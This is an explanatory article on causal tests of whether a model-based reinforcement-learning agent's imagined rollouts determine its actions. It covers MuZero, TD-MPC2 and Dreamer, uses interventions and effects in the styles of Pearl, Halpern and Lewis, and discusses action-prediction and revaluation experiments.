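# Causal tests of whether imagined rollouts determine a reinforcement-learning agent's actions

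## How agents use imagined rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to help choose what to do. Model-based agents have matched the strongest game programs at Go, chess and shogi, and they control simulated bodies with up to 39 action dimensions. Because the predictions concern the future, and some agents produce them as pictures, people may assume that they explain why the agent acted as it did.

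Whether that reading holds depends on how the agent is built. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction, shows its overseer a predicted video of itself turning left and reaching the loading bay, and then turns left. The video may have caused the turn, if the robot compared it with a predicted right turn and chose the better of the two. But the robot may instead have chosen the turn by reacting quickly to its camera image, and generated the video during or after that choice, only as a forecast. The overseer sees the same video and the same turn in every case.

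All of these arrangements already exist in robotics. World-action models, a recent kind of robot controller, predict future video frames as well as actions, and *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways they connect the two. Early systems generated a video of the future and then worked out which actions would produce it. Cosmos Policy generates actions, a future frame and a value estimate in one process. LaWAM predicts the actions first and generates its picture of the goal from them, which leaves the picture "downstream of action selection". Researchers still disagree about whether such a model has to generate the future at all when it acts, according to *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026).

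### The basic terms

At each time step the agent finds itself in a *state* (for the robot, where it is and what surrounds it) and takes an *action*, such as turning left. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number: 1 for a delivery, say, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

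r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state. The variant written Q estimates the expected return from taking a particular action in that state.

A *world model* predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Programmers can supply one, as they did for AlphaZero, the game program that knew the rules of chess and Go, or the agent can learn one from experience. Feed the model its own predicted state together with another hypothetical action, again and again, and the result is a *rollout*: a sequence of future states, rewards or values that the agent predicts for a sequence of actions it has not taken. Agents usually score a rollout of k steps by adding up its predicted rewards and putting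 the value function at the end, in place of everything that lies beyond:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₖ + γᵏ·V(sₖ)

An *encoder* network can compress the camera image or sensor readings into a list of numbers, called the latent state. The world model then predicts the next latent state, so the states in a rollout need not be pictures.

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares two uses of such a model. In *decision-time planning*, the agent runs rollouts to choose its next action. In *background planning*, it runs them during training to improve a policy that later acts without them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many agents do both. MuZero is one of these agents.

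### Tree search in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model. MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function, or encoder, turns past observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes any hidden state, real or imagined, and returns a value and a distribution over actions. At the current state, that distribution is the *policy prior*, the probabilities the network assigns to actions before any search.

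The search that follows is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree whose nodes are hidden states and whose branches are actions, and on every branch it records the number of visits, the mean value found so far and the prior probability. One simulation goes like this. Starting from the root, which is the encoded present, the search follows at each node the action with the highest pUCT score:

Q(a) + c · prior(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits(a))

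Q(a) is the mean value found down that branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other term is a bonus that is larger for actions with a higher prior probability and shrinks as the action is visited more. The factor c rises only slightly, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits. When the search reaches an action that has no node yet, it adds one, calling the dynamics function once to get the new state and reward and the prediction function once to get that state's value and prior. It then passes the rollout's score back up the path, averaging it into each branch's Q and adding one to each visit count.

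MuZero repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times per move in Atari games. The number of repetitions is its *search budget*. It then draws the real action, called the *search-selected action*, with a probability that rises with the action's visit count at the root. A temperature setting can strengthen the preference for the most visited action.

An invented example shows how the prior and the rollouts both affect that count. Suppose the robot's prior gives left 0.8 and right 0.2, and the rollouts put the value of left at 0.5 and of right at 0.6. After 16 simulations, 12 of them to the left, left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 4/13, or about 0.81, and right scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 4/5, or 0.80. The next simulation therefore goes left, even though right has the higher value estimate. After that visit, left scores 0.79 and right scores 0.81, so the search goes right. If both value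 estimates stayed fixed, about two thirds of the visits would have gone left after 50 simulations, and about two thirds right after 800, so the robot would mostly turn left after a short search and right after a long one.

In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so a simulation that stops mid-game returns only the value function's estimate for an imagined position. The dynamics function determines which position that is. Researchers cannot simply display this position as a board, because MuZero's training does not require the hidden state to match the real board or allow its reconstruction. The state only has to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy.

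### Sampled action sequences in TD-MPC2

Tree search works well when an agent has only a few possible moves. Robot motors take continuous commands, and a common way to choose them is model predictive control, in which the agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent that uses this method and tests it on 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. The agent has an encoder, a dynamics function, a reward predictor, a value function Q and a policy prior. Its planner, Model Predictive Path Integral (MPPI), does the following at every time step.

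1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state.
2. The planner assembles 512 candidate sequences of three actions each. The policy prior supplies 24 of them. The rest are random draws from a bell curve around the planner's current best guess, which starts out as the previous time step's plan moved forward by one.
3. The world model rolls out every candidate from the same latent state. Its score is the sum of the predicted rewards plus a terminal value, the value function's estimate for the point where the rollout stops.
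4. The planner keeps the 64 best candidates and refits the centre and width of the bell curve to them. Better candidates weigh exponentially more: with the published settings, one that scores two units higher counts about 2.7 times as much.
5. After six rounds of this (eight for bodies with 20 or more action dimensions), the agent draws an action from the final bell curve for the present moment and executes it. It discards the rest of the plan, except as a starting guess for the next time step.

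The agent therefore uses about 9,200 imagined steps to choose one action, and none of them commits it to any later action. If the overseer's screen showed the robot going left now and right two steps later, the agent could revise the right turn twice before making it.

TD-MPC2's rollouts cover only three steps of an episode of 500 decisions, and a terminal value estimates the return after that. On the DeepMind control tasks γ is 0.99, so if every step gave the same reward indefinitely, the three predicted rewards would make up about 3% of a candidate's score and the value function the other 97%. The three rewards may have much more influence on the choice of action, because the planner acts on differences between candidates and an event such as a stumble affects the rewards at once. Still, any claim that "the rollouts" chose an action in TD-MPC2 includes a large contribution from a value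 function that existed before planning began.

The policy prior also influences planning in more than one way. In the original TD-MPC, presented by Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, sequences proposed by the prior are dropped before the refit if they score badly. If they score well, they pull the result towards themselves in proportion to their estimated return. Only 24 of the 512 candidates come from the prior, but it also affects the scores of the rest. The value function needs an action to evaluate at the end of each rollout, and in the terminal term given by Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, that action comes from the prior. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), which works on robot control in the same style, calls the prior the actor and also uses it for both proposals and the actions at the ends of rollouts,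 while MPPI selects what the robot executes.

### Background planning in Dreamer

The Dreamer agents also imagine futures with a world model, but they do so during training. Their predecessor, PlaNet, used model predictive control, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In the third version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), training starts from a stored real observation, and a policy network, the actor, picks actions inside the world model for up to 16 steps. A value function, the critic, estimates the return beyond those steps. The update then raises the probability of actions whose predicted return exceeded the critic's estimate and lowers that of the others. This takes little enough computation to do in bulk. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on the second version,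 reports 2,500 imagined trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor.

When DreamerV3 acts, it encodes the current observation and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning," as Hafner and colleagues put it. The world model still maintains a running summary of past observations and actions, which the actor receives along with the encoded image. But when a DreamerV3 robot turns left at a junction, the model hasn't predicted where left or right would lead. The rollouts that influenced the turn all happened in training, perhaps millions of steps earlier, and none of them started from the robot's current visit to the junction.

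Dreamer is the agent best equipped to show an overseer images of what it imagines, because its world model includes a decoder that turns latent states back into images. MuZero and TD-MPC2 lack such a decoder in their standard forms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) used a modified DreamerV3 to explain an agent's behavior with generated images. Seventy people watched the agent fail to make coffee in a small game world, where an object had been moved, blocked or removed, and tried to identify the cause. Thirty-seven of them also saw images of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the correct action. These images came from an added "reverse" world model, which predicts backwards from an action to the state before it, and they significantly improved people's understanding of the policy. The images may well describe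 the policy accurately, but the actor did not use them to choose its actions and would have acted the same way without them.

### What the prior, the rollouts and the value function share

In MuZero and TD-MPC2, the executed action depends on three components: a policy prior that influences which futures the agent imagines, a world model that predicts those futures, and a value function that estimates the value of their final states. All three use the output of the same encoder. MuZero couples these components most closely because it trains every part jointly, so errors in the policy prior also change the encoder and the dynamics function. TD-MPC2 trains the encoder, dynamics, reward and value functions together, but updates from the prior's training change only the prior. Similarly, the actor's and critic's updates in Dreamer don't change the world model. In all three agents, however, the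 policy's input at the current step is the same latent state from which the rollouts start.

The prior and the rollouts both depend on the encoder's output, so predictions and actions have a common source. Suppose a robot's encoder fails to register a parked trolley in the left-hand corridor. Because the corridor looks clear, the prior favours left and the rollouts show a smooth passage there. The robot turns left. Its prediction and action agree, but they would also agree if it had followed the prior without using the rollouts. Since either process alone would have produced the turn, the agreement cannot show which one did.

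How closely the prior matches the search depends on how the prior was trained. MuZero trains its prior to predict the distribution of visit counts that the search produced in the same state. Through this process, called *amortisation*, the network learns to reproduce the planner's choices without running the planner. A well-trained MuZero prior will therefore often choose the same action as a search would, so past rollouts can influence a choice even when current rollouts don't change it.

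TD-MPC2 instead trains its prior to pick actions that the value function rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. No term in the prior's objective compares its actions with the planner's. Learning the value function requires a good next action for every stored transition, and Hansen and colleagues judged that running the planner for each one would take far too much computation, so they trained the prior to supply those actions. The planner influences the prior only indirectly, through the experience it collects and the value function they both use. To get a network that imitates the planner, Goh and colleagues had to add one, which they trained on recorded pairs of latent states and planner actions.

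## What it means for a rollout to determine an action

To find out whether an agent's rollouts affected its action, a researcher has to change the rollouts and see what happens to the action. But "the rollouts determined the action" can mean several things, and an experiment can support one meaning without establishing the others. A diagram of what affects what inside the agent helps distinguish these meanings.

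### The causal graph

In a causal graph, each node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first. For MuZero at a single time step, the graph starts with the observation, which determines the encoded state. The policy prior and the rollouts depend directly on the encoded state, and the value estimates depend directly on the rollouts' imagined states. The prior, the predicted rewards, the value estimates and the search budget determine the visit counts, and the agent draws its action from those counts.

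The prior also has an arrow to the rollouts, because it affects which actions the search tries. The rollouts affect one another too, since the value found in the tenth simulation can change which action the eleventh one tries. With a single node for all the rollouts and another for the counts, this would be a loop. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) covers only graphs without loops, so a careful version of the graph gives every simulation its own nodes, for which the single nodes are shorthand.

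TD-MPC2's graph has the same shape, with sampled action sequences in place of the tree and the refitted bell curve in place of the visit counts. DreamerV3 chooses its action from the encoded state without running any rollouts in between, so its graph has a different shape.

### Interventions, total effects and direct effects

An equation computes each node's value from the nodes with arrows into it. In Halpern's account, an *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. A researcher might set the imagined value of turning right to 0.4, whatever the world model predicted. The encoded state and the prior would stay the same, while the visit counts and the action would be recomputed from the new value. Showing the agent a different camera image is a much less targeted experiment because it changes both the prior and the rollouts.

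The *total effect* of a change is the difference it makes to an outcome when everything downstream can respond. The *direct effect* is the difference it makes when the researcher holds fixed the quantities between the change and the outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely, so it could cause clots directly without increasing them overall.

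Pearl distinguishes two ways of holding the in-between quantity Z fixed. For a *controlled* direct effect, the researcher chooses its value. For a *natural* direct effect, Z keeps the value it would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the reverse: the cause stays as it was, and only Z takes the value that the change would have given it. If x* is the original setting, x the new one and Y the outcome, then:

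natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

Suppose the robot is at the junction again, with a trolley parked in the left-hand corridor. When its encoder misses the trolley, the prior for left is 0.8, and the rollouts give left a value of 0.5 and right a value of 0.4. When the encoder detects the trolley, the prior for left drops to 0.5 and its value to 0.3. The table shows the number of visits to left out of 50 simulations under MuZero's search rule, with the values held fixed, for each of the four combinations of prior and value.

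| | Rollouts without the trolley | Rollouts with the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Prior without the trolley | 44 (turns left) | 34 (turns left) |
| Prior with the trolley | 32 (turns left) | 18 (turns right) |

Registering the trolley changes the agent's turn, but only through the rollouts and the prior together. The change in the rollouts alone reduces visits to left by 10 and the change in the prior alone reduces them by 12, but both together reduce them by 26. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems but need not in others, and a search that compares scores is not linear. So there is no general answer to what share of an action is due to the rollouts. Even the controlled effect of the rollouts depends on where the researcher fixes the prior. The trolley's appearance in the rollouts changes the turn when the prior is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8.

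Natural effects are fairly easy to measure in an agent, because a researcher can run the same network twice on the same observation, once unmodified and once with a change, and copy the rollout values from one run into the other. In medicine they are hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

### Five claims about rollouts

Some philosophers hold that every causal claim contains an implicit "rather than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a cake and becomes ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Claims about rollouts also differ in what they compare the actual rollouts with.

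1. The rollouts have some effect on how the agent selects its action.
2. The content of the rollouts matters, and not just the extra computation that comes with them.
3. The rollouts were *pivotal* in this state: without them, the agent would have acted differently.
4. A network that skips the rollouts could replace them.
5. Rollouts during training shaped the policy that the agent now has.

Reading the code is enough to confirm that a tree-search agent's rollouts have some effect, but not to settle any of the other claims. MuZero, for example, draws its action from the visit counts, and only simulations add to those counts, so without simulations it would have nothing to draw from.

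A search can run in full and add nothing, so the fact that it ran does not show that the content of its rollouts matters. If every rollout returned the same value, 50 simulations with a prior of 0.8 and 0.2 would end with 40 visits to left and 10 to right, the same proportions as the prior. Where content does matter, it has more than one source. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) warn in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's gains from search may come from the value network as well as from the learned model. They speculate that the model's main contribution is a more powerful way to represent values and policies. If so, the depth of the computation may matter more than the accuracy of the imagined future.

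The wiring alone does not show that the rollouts were pivotal. The action can depend on the visit counts, and the counts on the rollouts, without the action depending on the rollouts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats a well-known example of this kind by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had come. Mueller expects dependence to fail to carry through such chains often in neural networks, because they have so many parallel paths. In MuZero, it can fail at the last step, since a change in the rollouts can change the visit counts without changing which action has the most visits.

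Testing whether a network could replace the rollouts requires training a separate network and comparing it with the planner on states that were not in its training data. A close match would not show that the rollouts had no effect on the original agent's actions, because the network would have learned from choices that the rollouts helped to produce.

The claim about training is just as hard to judge from the finished agent, so Hamrick and colleagues trained several variants of MuZero. Some used search to compute the targets for the policy, some used it to choose actions during training, and the full version also used it at test time. The claim about training is true of DreamerV3, even though it runs no rollouts when it acts.

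### One junction at two search budgets

The junction from the previous section is a useful test case because every number in it is known. The prior is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and the estimated values from the rollouts are 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right. To keep the arithmetic simple, these values and the exploration factor c = 1.25 stay fixed, the search does not rescale values, unlike MuZero, and the robot always takes the most visited action.

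Running the pUCT loop, left keeps most of the visits until about 220 simulations, and then right takes the lead. The lead changes once the prior's bonus has shrunk far enough. When both actions have had half of N simulations, left's bonus exceeds right's by:

1.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) × √N / (1 + N/2)

Right can lead only if its advantage in value exceeds this threshold, which is about 0.20 at 50 simulations, 0.10 at 220 and 0.05 at 900. Right's actual advantage is 0.10. The next table shows the results at two budgets, with and without edits to right's imagined value.

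| Condition | 50 simulations | 900 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Search switched off | left | left |
| Search as normal | left (34 to 16) | right (632 to 268) |
| Right's value cut to 0.4 | left (44 to 6) | left (845 to 55) |
| Right's value raised to 0.75 | right (28 to 22) | right (785 to 115) |

At 50 simulations, the robot's rollouts are not pivotal, but their content still matters. Three tests could miss this because each finds the same action, a left turn: switching off the search, comparing the prior's top action with the search-selected action, and cutting right's value from 0.6 to 0.4. The cut does move ten visits to left, which a researcher would notice by recording the counts as well as the action. It cannot overturn a choice of left because it makes right look worse, but raising right's value to 0.75 does overturn that choice.

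With a budget of 900 simulations, all three researchers would see a change. The robot turns left instead of right without search, the prior's top choice differs from the search's, and the cut to 0.4 flips the choice from right to left. Only the budget has changed; the network and its predictions are the same as before. The result of a budget test also depends on which budgets it compares, since going from 50 simulations to 200 doesn't change the turn but going from 50 to 900 does.

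### Overdetermination and preemption

The prior and the search can agree for two different reasons, which comparing them can't distinguish. In the unedited junction at 50 simulations, the rollouts favor right, but the robot turns left because the prior outweighs them. Setting the prior to 0.5 for each action shows this, because right then gets 32 visits and left 18. If right's value is instead 0.4, left gets 32 visits and right 18 under the even prior, so the rollouts alone are enough to produce a left turn. The prior alone is also enough. This is *overdetermination*, in which two processes each suffice for the same action, so removing either one doesn't change it.

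Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the "but-for" test, by which A causes B if B would not have happened but for A, can fail when either of two causes would have been enough. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. By this test, neither caused the fire, even though something did.

Under Halpern's definition, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the events and the outcome happened. Second, the outcome would not have happened if the events had been different while some other variables, possibly none, stayed at their actual values. Third, no smaller subset of the events meets the first two conditions. In the forest, the lightning and the match are a cause only as a pair, and each is part of that cause. The same holds for the robot when the value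 of right is 0.4. Making the prior even and the imagined values equal removes left's lead and splits the visits 25 to 25. Left's higher prior and higher imagined value are therefore together the cause of the left turn, and a researcher has to remove both to discover this.

Switching off the search is a different kind of removal because it also opens a new route to the action. MuZero's prior selects the action by itself only when a researcher runs the network without search. This resembles *preemption*, in which a backup process would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but her throw is clearly what broke it. Halpern's definition counts her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. With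 that fixed, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this as a test of causation along a single path, with everything off the path held at its actual value.

For MuZero, we hold fixed the fact that the prior sent no command. Removing the search then leaves no action, so the search produced the left turn. This reasoning needs a variable that records whether the command came from the search or the prior. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper behind the definition that Halpern later modified, requires in general that, in a case of preemption, some variable take different values depending on which process was the actual cause. For an agent, a log of where each command came from would be enough.

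Still, the search may have produced the command without making it "left" rather than "right". Halpern describes another, similar case. An engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives either way. In a model with variables only for the switch, the track and the arrival, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. In a model with a separate variable for each track, it did, unless one rules out comparisons with abnormal situations. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. For the robot, the choice of variables should probably depend on the question being asked. To find out which program moved the wheels, an engineer needs a model that includes how the command was produced. An overseer who wants to know why the robot went left needs one that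 includes the alternatives.

A better test for the overseer comes from David Lewis's later theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Lewis varies a cause over a range and checks whether the effect varies too, rather than removing the cause. In his example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The soldiers would have acted differently if the major had shouted a different order, but not if only the sergeant had.

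At the unedited junction, the same method shows how the influence of the prior and the rollouts changes with the simulation budget. With 50 simulations, both affect the action. Right would win if left's prior fell below about 0.65 or if, with that prior at 0.8, right's value rose above about 0.70. With 900 simulations, left would not get most of the visits whatever its prior, so the rollouts override the prior. This is less clear-cut in a real search, which has to visit an action before it has a rollout-based value for it. If the prior for right were close to zero, the search might never visit right, and so never estimate its higher value.

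Mueller similarly recommends that researchers studying neural networks inject activity as well as remove it, and intervene on several components at once. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect. There is more reason to expect it in a MuZero agent, because amortisation deliberately trains the prior to match the search, which makes the two redundant. Once the prior has learned the visit shares of the 900-simulation search, about 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, switching the search off at this junction no longer changes the turn.

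### One state or a whole episode

All these results concern one frozen state. The researcher restores the same observation and weights, changes one thing, and records the next action. Comparing two runs also requires accounting for chance, because MuZero can sample its action in proportion to the visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one. Lewis's definition for chancy events fits this case, since it says an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without it. At 50 simulations, cutting the value of a right turn to 0.4 raises the probability of a left turn from 68% to 88%. The edit has a clear effect on a robot that samples its turns, even though the most visited action stays the same.

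Small differences like this one compound over an episode. If the robot passed ten such junctions, it would turn left at all of them about 2% of the time without the edit and about 28% of the time with it. Rare effects also add up. Suppose rollouts are pivotal in 1% of states, independently, and an episode has 500 decisions, as TD-MPC2's do. A researcher who tested one state at a time would find no change in 99 cases out of 100, but about 99% of episodes would contain at least one decision that the rollouts had changed.

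After the first changed action, the two runs are no longer in the same state. The camera image differs, so the prior and the next rollouts differ too. Any later difference in behaviour then combines the effect of the current rollouts with the effect of being in a different state. Comparing whole episodes therefore measures what Pearl calls a total effect, which includes every path through later observations.

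Researchers usually summarise an episode by its return. Hamrick and colleagues, for instance, judged their variants by the reward the agents obtained, which measures how much search helps on average, not whether it determined a particular action. Return can also stay the same when actions change, as when a robot with search switched off takes a different corridor but reaches the loading bay equally fast. In a simulator that can restore an earlier state, a researcher can link changes in action to changes in return by switching search off for a single decision and back on for the rest of the episode. The difference in return from episodes with search left on, averaged over many repeats, is then due to the rollouts at that decision and includes their later consequences.

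## Evidence from behaviour alone

Switching search off for a single decision requires control over the agent's program. Researchers often can only watch what the agent does and perhaps read a log of its rollouts. They can still check how well the rollouts predict its actions, or change the environment and see whether its choices change accordingly.

### Predicting actions from plans

If an agent's rollouts determine its actions, seeing the rollouts should help an observer predict the actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this helps in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each, then trained a separate network, the predictor, to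 forecast each agent's behaviour from that agent's internal computations.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned world model | The most visited rollout |
| Thinker | A network that learns how to use a world model for planning | All rollouts and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | A recurrent network that computes for several internal steps per action, without a world model | The hidden state at each internal step |
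| IMPALA | A network with no planning | The activity of its last convolutional layer |

The predictor also received the current state and the action the agent had just chosen. It forecast the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. In another task, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, which did not affect the game, and the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

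With 50,000 recorded steps as training data, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it, or about 83% and 97% per action if errors were independent. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved the action forecasts but did not improve the blue-tile forecasts, probably because the tile does not affect reward and those agents can ignore it. Chung and colleagues leave open whether DRC's hidden state contains a plan or just a description of the board that is easier to learn from.

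Forecasts based on rollouts could give an overseer early warning of an agent's actions, but a rollout can predict an action well without causing it. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, but neither agent used the model to choose its actions. They then ran each agent's policy inside the model for five steps and gave the resulting rollout to the predictor. These forecasts were better than those from MuZero's and Thinker's own plans. The rollouts predicted IMPALA's actions very well without influencing them, because they applied the same policy to almost the same states.

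MuZero's plans may predict its actions for a similar reason, since both depend on the same encoded state and policy prior. The most visited rollout would therefore also predict the actions of an agent that acted from the prior alone fairly well. The predictor was also forecasting later actions, each of which MuZero would choose with a new search. High accuracy shows that later searches mostly select the actions in the current plan, which could happen even if no search changed the action favoured by the prior. Predicting the current action is no better as evidence, because a MuZero agent that always takes the most visited action matches the first step of its most visited rollout by construction.

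It would be useful to run MuZero's prior through the world model without any search and give the predictor that rollout instead of the plan. If the predictor did as well with this rollout, its accuracy with the plan would not be evidence that search mattered. Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero, partly because the full agent would have to search again at every imagined step, which would require a model that stays accurate for ten steps instead of five. Simulating only the prior would avoid that problem.

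Chung and colleagues also made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, which led it to imagine a box passing through a wall. They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which their deterministic model couldn't represent. And they displayed the player's character up to one step away from its true position. Action forecasts from MuZero's and Thinker's plans generally lost less accuracy than those from simulations of DRC and IMPALA, while the results for the blue tile were mixed. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can still produce a usable plan from poor imagined states if its values and rewards are good, whereas a simulated policy has to react to distorted states unlike any in its training.

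MuZero could make these moves because it follows faulty plans, or because its prior, which learns from its searches, has picked up the same faults and produces the moves by itself. The researchers also trained only one agent of each kind per setting, and MuZero trained with the poor model from the start, so its prior and value function changed along with its plans.

### Explaining behaviour with imagined episodes

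Imagined futures can also be used to describe how an agent behaves in general. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) did this in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*. Their agent has to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, preferably after collecting three fuel pods, while an adversary chases it. It uses model predictive control, ranking sequences of moves by the reward predicted with a learned world model.

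The researchers recorded real episodes and also had the agent play whole episodes inside its world model from random starting positions. They trained decision trees on each set, which make predictions by checking simple conditions about positions and distances. One tree predicted from the starting position whether the agent would succeed, and another predicted what it would head for next. For example, the tree trained on real episodes predicts that the agent will go straight to the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the fuel pod nearest the goal. The researchers then tested all the trees on the same real episodes. The table gives each tree's accuracy, followed in brackets by its *balanced accuracy*, which counts rare and common results equally.

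| Prediction | Tree from real episodes | Tree from imagined episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 86.9% (65.9%) | 85.9% (63.1%) |
| Next target | 78.4% (43.6%) | 75.5% (37.8%) |

The trees based on imagined episodes were almost as good as those based on real ones, but the low balanced accuracy means both sets did much worse on rare cases. Always guessing "success" would already give a balanced accuracy of 50% for the outcome.

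Acharya and colleagues did not test whether rollouts drive the agent's actions. They generated the imagined episodes separately from the rollouts that the planner compared when choosing its real moves, and they did not alter any rollout to see whether a move changed. We know that rollouts affected this agent's moves only because of how its planner works. Acharya and colleagues point out that the method also applies to agents without a world model. A purely reactive agent with the same habits could therefore produce the same tree. The trees were not unique even as descriptions of behaviour, since those from real and imagined episodes had similar accuracy but ranked the conditions differently.

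### Revaluation in animals

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals, whose plans they can't read. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food or out of habit. In an *outcome-devaluation* experiment, the researcher makes the food unpleasant, for example by pairing it with poison, and then returns the rat to the lever. If the rat presses because it expects that food, it should now press less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's finding that devaluation reduced pressing after moderate training but not after very long training.

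The lever must not deliver any food during this test, because food that now makes the animals ill would itself punish the habit of pressing. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, animals kept pressing for such a food as long as none arrived, but untreated animals pressed less once the lever delivered it again. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a milder version, in which mice are fed for 45 minutes before the test, either with the flavour they had earned in training or with a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned.

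The result applies only to the behaviour tested, not to the animal as a whole. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that, after long training, mice adjusted their licking and checks for food to the food's new value but kept pressing the lever. An artificial agent could likewise plan in some states and act out of habit in others.

### The local change test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted this idea to reinforcement learning. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. Their environments have two goals, T1 and T2, far apart, and no other rewards.

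1. The agent trains in the whole environment, where T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2. From most places, the best policy is to go to T1.
2. The reward for T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment again. At intervals, the researchers pause learning, place it roughly midway between the goals and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

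The discount factor must be close to 1, or the agent would prefer the nearer goal. With γ = 0.97, as in their grid environment, doubling the reward offsets about 23 extra steps, since 0.97²³ is about 0.5.

An agent that can work out the consequences of the new reward should go to T2 from the very first test. The *LoCA regret* measures how far it falls short:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in test i that reach T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. On the grid, an agent that used a table as its model and planned thoroughly had a regret of 0, even when it learned the model ten times more slowly. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, had a regret of about 14,900.

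MuZero was tested on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom with the car almost at rest. MuZero's best regret was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no model. MuZero therefore did better than Sarsa(λ) but did not adjust at once. Doubling its search budget from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference.

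Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that a regret between those extremes is difficult to interpret. Once the agent can train everywhere again, it can relearn the task from direct experience, and better exploration or a better representation of the state would also speed this up. Research on adaptive robots often concerns this kind of relearning. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent needed about 40,000 steps of further training to move from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car moved.

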